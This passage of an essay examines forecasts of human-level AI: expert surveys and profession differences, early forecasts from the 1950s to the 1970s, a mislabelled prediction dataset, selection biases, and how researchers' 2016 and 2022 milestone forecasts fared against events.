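| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All four groups together | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The median date from people at the philosophy conference, many of whom were not computer scientists, differed by only two years from that of the most cited AI authors. People at the AGI conferences gave a median date ten years earlier than those authors did. This may be a selection effect rather than a result of working on AGI, since someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to attend a conference about it. The AGI attendees also had the highest response rate and made up 42% of the sample, which helps explain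 why the overall median matches theirs. The simple average of the four groups' medians is 2047.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence in 2011. Computer scientists and other academics there gave similar dates. But a survey this small could miss a difference of decades, and everyone in it had chosen to spend several days discussing intelligent machines. An economist or biologist at such a conference may have more in common with the computer scientists there than with other economists or biologists.

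### The LEAP panel's four groups

LEAP comes closest to a proper test, because its organisers recruited several professions and ask them all the same questions. Murphy and colleagues divided the 339 experts into computer scientists (76), AI industry workers (76), economists (68) and specialists from policy organisations and think tanks (119), then compared the groups' forecasts in 408 statistical tests. The difference between groups was significant at the 5% level in 32 tests (7.8%), meaning that a difference so large would arise less than 5% of the time if the groups held the same views.

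By that definition, 408 tests would produce about 20 significant results (5% of 408 is 20.4) even if profession made no difference. The actual count was 32, about 12 more. If the tests were independent, the number of false positives would have a standard deviation of √(408 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. A count of 32 would then be 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number, which happens by chance roughly once in a hundred times. This would be fair evidence of some real differences, though not of many.

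But the tests are not independent. Four groups form six pairs, so if the organisers compared every pair on every question, the 408 tests would cover 68 questions. If the economists on the panel by chance give unusually low answers to one question, they may differ significantly from all three other groups, so one chance result would produce three significant differences. Each panellist also answers many questions, so a few unusually enthusiastic people in one group can shift its answers on all of them.

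This kind of dependence leaves the expected number of false alarms at 20.4 but makes the actual number vary much more. In the extreme case where the six tests on each question always agreed, there would be only 68 separate tests, each counted six times, and the standard deviation would be 6 × √(68 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 10.8. A count of 32 would then be only 1.1 standard deviations above the expected number, which is unremarkable. In practice the six tests will not agree perfectly, but answers to different questions are also related, which adds more variation. The count of 32 is therefore compatible with either no real differences between the professions or a few.

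The results are better evidence against a large effect of profession than against a modest one, so they do not show that the professions think alike. If individual panellists' dates for some event had a standard deviation of 20 years, then with 76 people in one group and 68 in the other, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of 20 × √(1/76 + 1/68), or 3.3 years. It would have to exceed about 6.5 years to count as significant. If computer scientists on average really did expect the event five years before economists, the test would detect that difference only about a third of the time. It would almost always detect a difference of 20 years.

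None of the 408 tests concerned the date of AGI, because the organisers first asked about it in the spring of 2026, after Murphy and colleagues had published their comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a median date of 2050 for all the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, but no separate dates for computer scientists and economists. If the professions agree on most questions about AI's progress and use, they may also roughly agree on when AGI will arrive, but this is an inference, and the date of AGI could be an exception.

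The panel has no group of neuroscientists, so even if its four groups didn't differ at all, that wouldn't show whether people who study the brain expect AGI later. NeurIPS accepts some work on neuroscience, so a few people with that training have probably answered the AI Impacts surveys, but Grace and colleagues don't report their answers separately. To isolate the effect of knowing about the brain, someone would have to ask neuroscientists and computer scientists the same question at the same time, and compare people from similar regions.

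LEAP shows larger differences between experts and the general public. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

The organisers also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median answer was 2028 among the superforecasters, 2030 among the experts and 2037 among the public. As with AGI, the superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting record, expected faster progress than the experts.

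LEAP's date is 2050, later than the 2042 of the last AI Impacts survey, although one would expect it to be earlier. LEAP's target is easier in most respects, because it omits physical work and allows a higher cost, and its panellists answered more than a year later, when most published forecasts had moved to earlier dates. The economists and policy specialists on LEAP's panel might explain its later date, but this comparison is not enough to conclude that they do.

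But LEAP also asked when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than AGI itself. It required a system that anyone can buy, and it reports the median answer instead of an average curve. Any of these choices could produce an eight-year gap, whoever was on the panel.

### Two smaller surveys of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that making current kinds of AI larger would produce AGI. AAAI did not ask when they expected AGI, so this result does not show that experts expect a long wait, though news reports often present it that way. Some of the 76% could think that AGI needs a new idea and that someone will have it in 2029.

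An October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews suggests how common that combination is. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI answered online. Of these, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% of respondents said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Because the two groups add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents, or 19 people, must belong to both.

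A few answers are harder to reconcile. If AGI already exists, existing methods were enough to build it, but 22.3% of respondents thought AGI had arrived and only 19.4% said that existing methods were sufficient. At least three people must have believed that AGI exists without saying that current methods can produce it. Some respondents may have used a different definition for each question, or answered quickly.

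The median answer in this survey falls between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the dates from AI Impacts and LEAP, at least partly because Cybernews set an easier target. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained on. This definition leaves out physical work and cost, and it requires far less than every task. The respondents also answered almost two years after those in the last AI Impacts survey.

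The sample is too small and too loosely defined to show that researchers in general have changed their minds. Even if Cybernews had chosen the 103 respondents at random from all AI researchers, the 66% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Contributing to one unreviewed paper was enough to qualify, and Playtech.ro gives no response rate. People who feel strongly about AI may also have been more willing to answer.

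### Dates and accuracy

Comparing the dates given by different professions would not show which profession, if any, was right. If respondents in four professions all said 2050, they might have read the same articles and made the same mistake. A whole field's forecasts can also move together, as AI researchers' did by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

On questions where LEAP's professions agree, none of them can be much more accurate than the others. If two professions give the same distribution of answers to each question, their average scores must be the same, and small differences in their answers can produce only small differences in their scores. Suppose every economist gives an event a 20% chance and every computer scientist gives it 24%. Their Brier scores would be 0.64 and about 0.58 if it happens, and 0.04 and about 0.06 if it doesn't.

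The date someone gives for human-level AI seems to be a poor guide to their accuracy on other questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, using their forecasts of AI's progress during 2025. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two forecasters can expect the same test scores next year and still give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart.

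## Public forecasts since the 1950s

Forecasts from the 1950s to the 1970s are old enough to check, while most of the dates that survey respondents gave are still in the future. Some of the best-known early forecasts were about targets easier than human-level AI, and a journalist may have invented one of them. Critics still often quote the early forecasts as evidence that experts have always thought human-level AI was about ten years away.

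### The famous early forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found the original texts of many early forecasts and read them in context. The table lists several of these forecasts, along with two by Alan Turing and Claude Shannon.

| Forecaster | Target | Date | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A program that average questioners mistake for a person at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Single feat |
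| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | The world chess champion, an important new theorem, music of real aesthetic value, and most psychological theories in the form of programs | 1967 | Single feats |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines that can handle the whole range of problems people handle | "Visible future" | Human-level AI |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Human-level AI |
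| Claude Shannon, 1960 | Something close to the robots of science fiction | 1970–1975 | Unclear |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | A machine that can design a better machine and take on the hardest problems in science | 1978 | Human-level AI or beyond |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Human-level AI |

The oldest forecast in the table also has the longest timeline. American Heritage quotes Turing as predicting that a program able to hold a short conversation was "about fifty years" away.

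Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave his lecture with Newell at a dinner for operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) set the ten-year deadline only for the four feats. It gave no date for the larger claim, that machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon and Newell had some evidence for their optimism. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention a program that found proofs of theorems, another that played decent checkers, and a computer that composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina.

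The chess forecast clearly failed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the lecture and thirty after the deadline. The other three are harder to judge, because people can argue about which theorems are important and which critics count. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old long-range forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

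According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, some early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. On that view, a forecast about chess was nearly a forecast of human-level AI. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who had used a chess forecast to date human-level AI would have been wrong even if the chess forecast was right.

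Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965, the year of his book *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline in 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services.

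I think this doubt is too generous to Simon, since people can keep a comparative advantage over machines that are better at everything. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast. If there are only a few such machines, it makes sense to give them the accounts and leave the ditches to people. Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from what people would do "economically". So he forecast the capability that HLMI requires, but not that machines would do every task more cheaply than people. The machines of 1980 had nothing like that capability.

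Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in a television film that he confidently expected laboratories to produce "something not too far from the robots of science-fiction fame" within 10 to 15 years (quoted in Stone, 2024, *AI versus the human brain*). The transcript of CBS's *The Thinking Machine* labels the speaker only as "Scientist 2", but the record of the film in MIT's *The Thinking Machine* (1961) lists Shannon among the people who appear. MIT made the film for its 1961 centenary, and many people date the quotation to that year, but Lint Trap of History's *The Thinking Machine* gives the broadcast date as 26 October 1960.

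It isn't clear what would have made the forecast correct, because science fiction has robots of every level of ability. Shannon was also much more cautious in a 1963 article, where he wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Whether he seems like an optimist or a sceptic therefore depends on whether one looks at the film or the article.

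The table's earliest deadline for human-level AI comes from *Life* magazine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and later called the quotation "made up".

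Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach. Darrach's article describes Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, rolling down a corridor and searching offices. But Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who led the project, said the team was changing computers at the time and never showed Darrach anything. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald". Minsky may still have said it, and he had an obvious reason to deny it later. Minsky remembered agreeing at the time with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that estimate is from 1981.

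Minsky was too optimistic even if we disregard the disputed quotation. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which suggests a date in the 1990s.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, made several forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or somewhere between 1972 and 1989, if people built one within a century at all. In 1962 he said 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed every human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, although the 1970 forecast may describe a slightly harder target.

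### Doubters in the same period

The founders' forecasts were not representative of what researchers believed. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. Most therefore expected it to take at least 20 years, although Darrach may have been right that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers.

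However, the survey's 20-year answers expired in 1992 and its 50-year answers in 2022. Unless the systems of 2022 already had adult human-level intelligence, 59% of respondents, including the median respondent, expected it too soon, and only 42% were right.

Some people argued openly with the optimists. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers and then described their limits. John McCarthy, one of the field's leading researchers, told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

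The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a longer critique in 1965. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading it, he judged that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

Shannon, who had helped to found the field, had doubts too, so the examples of Pierce and Dreyfus don't by themselves show that outsiders see a field more clearly than the people in it. One of his reasons was that computers and brains work very differently. A single bad connection would usually make a computer malfunction, while a brain can lose many parts and carry on. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work in partnership for 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

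Simon and Newell, who made the best-known overconfident forecast, had seriously studied human thought, though not the brain's biology. They used their programs to predict how people solve problems, and one of their four ten-year forecasts was about psychology. These few forecasters are far too small a sample to compare professions.

After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI arriving in the next few decades. Companies became excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks they mostly hoped for expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem. In 1984, senior researchers used the term "AI winter" to warn their colleagues that inflated expectations could end in another collapse.

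A search for published forecasts found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. This fits poorly with Stone's description of AGI within ten years as "an infinitely renewable prediction". His two examples are Shannon's film and a remark by Hassabis in 2024, and hardly anyone published a date for much of the time between them.

### An error about who the experts were

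That search was part of the only project that seemed to show whether expertise affects forecasts of human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, paid two researchers to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Stuart Armstrong took the middle of it. If a forecaster gave a date only for AI below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. He and Kaj Sotala then compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts" and found almost the same pattern in both. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the experts' predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-experts' (39%). They concluded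 that experts showed no sign of adding anything.

If this were correct, years of work on AI would make no visible difference to the date a person gave. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert.

It did have a column for how each forecaster had reached the prediction. The possible entries included a causal model, a philosophical argument, "expert authority" and "non-expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority" and 33 had something else, which matched the sizes of the two groups in the paper. No other column could plausibly have produced those numbers. Somebody had misread the column as showing whether each forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been a mistake.

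"Expert authority" appears to have covered both experts who gave a date without further justification and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, counted as an expert because he had reported researchers' opinions. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert because his prediction was not recorded as "expert authority". Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another.

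Mixing the groups can hide a real difference. Suppose real experts on average give dates 30 years earlier than everyone else. If 90% of the supposed experts and 60% of the supposed non-experts are real experts, the averages of the two groups will differ by only 30% of 30 years, or nine years. A nine-year difference would be easy to miss among 95 predictions in which gaps of fifty years are common. Grace found about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group and thought another 30 doubtful for other reasons, so the real amount of mixing is uncertain.

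The comparison showed that people who cite expert judgement give much the same dates as people who offer models or arguments. This is not very surprising if, as Grace suggests, chance often determines whether someone mentions their reasons.

### The predictions regrouped

AI Impacts later edited the collection and classified the forecasters by what they worked on. It removed survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added missing ones, leaving 65 predictions (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median predicted dates for those made since 2000. Armstrong separately calculated how far in the future each group's predicted dates were.

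| Group | People since 2000 | Median date since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The last two columns must include predictions from before 2000, because neither 47% nor 13% matches a whole number of people out of six. The percentages would fit 13 AGI researchers, 22 other AI researchers, 15 futurists and 8 others.

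The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI to arrive 18 years earlier than the median researcher in other areas of AI did, and 68 years earlier than the median for the "others" group, which is based on six people. This reverses the original finding, but on very little data. If the group sizes above are right, 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years. That difference is about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in nine.

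The dates are also rough. AI Impacts recorded the year by which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Someone who said that AI would obviously exist before the year 3000 would be recorded as predicting 3000, even if they privately expected it in 2040. The predictions were made over a span of at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier, which could explain part of the gap.

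Still, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the median date from people at AGI conferences was ten years earlier than the median from the most cited AI authors. So what a person works on probably is related to the date they give, though this doesn't show that AGI researchers know something the others don't.

### How optimists come to dominate the record

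People choose their careers partly based on what they think is possible. AI Impacts points out that if only those most optimistic about a field enter it, its members will be too optimistic even if they are as good at forecasting as outsiders.

In a hypothetical large group of students, guesses for the arrival of human-level AI average 2060, which is the correct date, with random errors and a standard deviation of 20 years. If all the students who guess a date before 2050, and no others, become AI researchers, they will make up about 31% of the group and their average guess will be 2037. The average forecast in a survey of AI researchers would then be 23 years too early, even though they had reasoned no worse than the other students. If their training then taught them facts that pointed to a later date, their forecasts would improve but might still be more optimistic than those of outsiders.

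Publication adds a second selection effect. Researchers who expect human-level AI in a century or two may never mention it, because that is less exciting to write about than human-level AI in ten years. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications said nothing about how soon human-level AI would come. People who think it is impossible are also missing from the forecasts, because they have no date to give.

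AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In about half of the seven comparisons, the surveys gave later dates, and in the rest the dates were roughly the same. Among AI researchers, for example, the median date was 2062 in one set of interviews and 2051 in public statements. AI Impacts estimates the typical difference at around a decade but calls the comparison rough because it had to guess which groups were similar. If this estimate is about right, someone who relies on quotations in the news will think experts expect human-level AI about ten years sooner than they do.

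The people who collect forecasts also introduce bias. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from only three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, so MIRI's contractors would have found them easily. Contractors who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different predictions.

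### The claim that people predict AI within their own lifetime

Some critics suspect that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Minsky, who died in 2016, could be an example. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

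Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected date of death, before or after. Some would fall in that range by chance. For example, if the gaps were spread evenly from 40 years before death to 40 years after it, one in eight would, or about seven of the 55. Twelve is somewhat more than that, so there may be a weak tendency, but most of the predictions don't fit the supposed law.

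Age provides a better test. If people predict that human-level AI will arrive at the end of their lives, and they expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old should predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten. In the edited dataset, the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero. Neither test depends on who was an expert, so Grace's discovery does not affect them.

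Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different suspicion, that forecasters always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, and far enough off that nobody will check it during the researcher's career. Ignoring the faulty labels, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. But people who honestly expected the problem to take about two decades would have given the same answers, so we can't infer their motive from the concentration.

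### What past failures imply about the next forecast

Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and these had given much the same waiting times as the rest. Similarly, in the edited dataset, predictions made before 2000 put human-level AI about as many years ahead as later ones did, except that six made before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years.

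Most predictions in the dataset were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for opinion to shift. They are therefore weak evidence that forecasters say "a few decades" whatever the state of the technology, which would make their forecasts useless for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Since then, the date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved by 13 years in a little over a year, so AI researchers do sometimes change their minds about how long the wait will be.

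The failed forecasts are also closer to one large mistake than to a dozen independent ones. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy knew one another's work and shared many assumptions, including that success on well-defined problems such as chess would soon lead to success on everything else. When that assumption turned out to be false, their forecasts failed together. Their failures count heavily against a new forecast that rests on the same assumption, but much less against others.

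Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance of human-level AI from the historical record alone. If an event has failed to happen in *n* periods, and we know nothing else about it, the rule puts its chance in the next period at 1/(*n* + 2). Human-level AI has failed to arrive in the roughly seven decades since Simon and Newell's lecture, so its chance in the next decade would be 1/9, or 11%. That is well above zero, but low enough to be a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of human-level AI within ten years without other evidence.

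Chess shows why this rule is not enough on its own. By November 1987, computers had failed to beat the world champion in the three decades since the lecture, and the rule would have given them a 20% chance of doing so in the next decade. Deep Blue won in the tenth year. Forecasters in 1987 could have made a better estimate by looking at how strong chess programs had become, which would have been far more informative than the fact that Simon and Newell had been wrong.

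Progress toward human-level AI is harder to measure than chess skill, which has a rating, but some forecasters also predict intermediate steps. In *Rise of the Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1999 that a machine with human intellectual abilities would exist by 2040. He also predicted that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots, with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In 2010 people could buy a small robot that vacuumed, but not one that did the other chores. This failed prediction doesn't refute his 2040 forecast, but it gave readers a reason to trust that forecast less.

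## Researchers' milestone forecasts checked against events

People could check Moravec's intermediate milestone, household robots, decades before his date for human-level AI. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 such milestones, including folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning at poker. By mid-2023 the 2016 forecasts looked fairly good and the 2022 forecasts looked bad, although both groups came from the same field and answered the same questions.

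### The questions and the verdicts

The organisers asked when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. As with HLMI, some respondents answered in years and others in probabilities. In 2023 each person gave estimates for only four tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates, according to Grace and colleagues.

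The tasks are often harder than their short names suggest. To pass the Go milestone, a program must beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. Lee Sedol, a former champion, has probably played about 50,000 games, while the program that beat him had probably played a hundred million against itself. The laundry robot has to work as fast and as well as the median employee in a clothing shop.

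People outside a laboratory can't easily tell what it could achieve within a year, so graders mostly check whether AI has already done a task in public. This method can unfairly mark a forecast as wrong when nobody has attempted the task. Respondents in 2016 were 90% sure that by 2022 AI would be able to beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down structures with a catapult. AI had not beaten them by 2023, perhaps because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

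Graders also disagree about whether AI has already reached a milestone. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 answers separately. They compared verdicts in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, the forum copy of Levermore's post. Levermore had ruled that AI could not yet write an essay worth a high grade, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. Alexander thought it obviously could. Levermore had also counted the milestone for the video game StarCraft as met, but he changed his mind when Alexander pointed out that DeepMind's program beat 99.8% of players but not the champions.

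### The 2016 answers

The table shows some of the milestones with Alexander's verdicts as of June 2023. Each forecast is the median year for a 50% chance.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Year achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
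| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Compose a song that passes for a particular artist's | 2026 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

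Alexander counted six milestones that came sooner than the 2016 respondents had forecast and six that came later or were overdue. He concluded that the respondents leaned towards neither optimism nor pessimism. His full table lists eight in the second group, three that came up to a year late and five that were overdue, but the split is still fairly even.

The two kinds of error cancel out in the total, but they occurred on different tasks. Of the nine milestones respondents expected before 2023, only poker arrived on time. The six milestones that came early had all been forecast for 2026. Respondents were too optimistic about the tasks they thought were close, which included several games and the laundry, and too pessimistic about some they thought were ten years away, most of which involved language or code.

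Levermore scored the same answers and also found the total about right. Respondents had expected around nine milestones by February 2023, and he judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

The respondents' score of 0.21 was only slightly better than that of a forecaster who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance. That forecaster would also have expected nine to happen, and would have scored 0.22. The respondents did have some idea which tasks would come first. Of the eight milestones they thought at least 50% likely by then, four had happened, compared with six of the other 24. Levermore's method also rounded most of their probabilities down, which probably made their score slightly worse.

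### The 2022 answers

Only about 6% of the people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Alexander found that nine of their 32 milestones had happened by June 2023, all of them sooner than forecast and none later. (He left out two that he had counted as achieved when he graded the 2016 answers, speech transcription and filming a scene from a new angle. With those, the nine become eleven.)

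No forecast could have been overdue in June 2023, because the earliest date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so the lack of late milestones is uninformative. The sizes of the errors are much better evidence. Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the respondents' 90% range, meaning respondents had given each less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come that early.

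The eight misses were not independent, though. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, achieved five of the nine milestones. The respondents' median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years. One mistaken belief about language models could have produced all five errors.

Some of the milestones had already happened when the organisers asked about them in 2022. The poker program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the median forecast for a machine reaching this level was 2027. By 2021, AI could also write simple Python code and sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes, but respondents expected both in 2025.

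Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander checked this against ChatGPT's five milestones. No system had yet done those tasks, so the questions were not confusing in the same way, but respondents still named dates years away. A misunderstanding may therefore explain the poker answer, but not the general pattern.

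The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve tasks. They expected Angry Birds to come first. Alexander put the correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks AI achieved at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

### Forecasts at a fixed distance

Alexander argues that many respondents had not worked out when a task would become possible, so they named a number of years that sounded reasonable. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of human-level AI always put it about 30 years away. For a narrower task, "six years" might mean that the task is difficult but people are making progress. Someone who thought this would say 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022.

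If respondents had kept to the same calendar dates, the forecasts would not have moved between the surveys. If they had kept to the same distances, every forecast would have moved six years later. The median move was three years, halfway between. (The average was only about one year, because respondents brought three forecasts much closer: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam contest by 24 and a best-selling novel by 14.)

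The high-school essay shows how this habit can make one survey look accurate and the next inaccurate. In 2016 the median respondent said seven years, or 2023, which was exactly right by Alexander's grading. The same answer in 2022 would have meant 2029, six years too late. The 2022 respondents actually said three years, or 2025, so they had updated considerably but still missed by two years. A group that says "seven years" every year will be right once, and anyone who grades only that survey will think the group understood the technology.

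Respondents' preference for round numbers supports Alexander's explanation. The median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks in 2016, and exactly five years for 16 in 2022. But the median shift of three years in the forecast dates doesn't describe most tasks well. Eight dates moved by one year, mostly because "ten years" had become "five years", and twelve moved by five years or more. Respondents seem to have kept roughly the same date for some tasks and roughly the same number of years away for others.

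A forecast that stays the same number of years away isn't always a mistake either. If a forecaster thinks a task has an 11% chance of success each year, the cumulative chance passes 50% after about six years. If those six years pass without success and nothing else has changed, the forecaster should again say six years. And respondents who thought in 2016 that AI would master StarCraft by 2020 couldn't repeat that date in 2022. It is more damaging that respondents named distant dates for tasks that AI had already done or was about to do.

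Big news such as the release of ChatGPT can also overcome forecasters' habit of placing milestones a fixed number of years away. Grace and colleagues report that forecast dates moved one year earlier on average between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Had respondents kept milestones the same number of years away, every date would have moved more than a year later. Yet in 2023, four years after Pluribus beat professional poker players, respondents still expected AI to win at Angry Birds before it could win the World Series of Poker.

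Grace and colleagues found that, over the longer period since 2016, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, while the forecast for HLMI had moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047. Both changes could be right if researchers now expected the last steps before HLMI to follow quickly, but the forecasts look more like separate guesses than the result of one model of progress.

### The milestones in 2026

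In 2016, respondents gave 15 of the milestones a 50% chance each of being feasible by 2026, so about seven or eight should be feasible by now if the forecasts were accurate. Alexander counted six in 2023. The forecasts were about right if one or two of the other nine have since become feasible, and too cautious if most of them have. The nine include producing two kinds of song, reading aloud as well as a voice actor, assembling any Lego set, and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres with a two-legged robot.

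The two song milestones are difficult to grade. One requires a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by, for example, Taylor Swift, so a grader would need a blind listening test. The other requires a song "good enough" to reach the American Top 40, but a song could be good enough without ever entering the chart. The laundry milestone requires a timed comparison with shop employees, so a video of a robot folding shirts would not be enough. If a robot passes that test in 2026, the 2016 forecast will have been about five years too early and the 2022 forecast a year too late.

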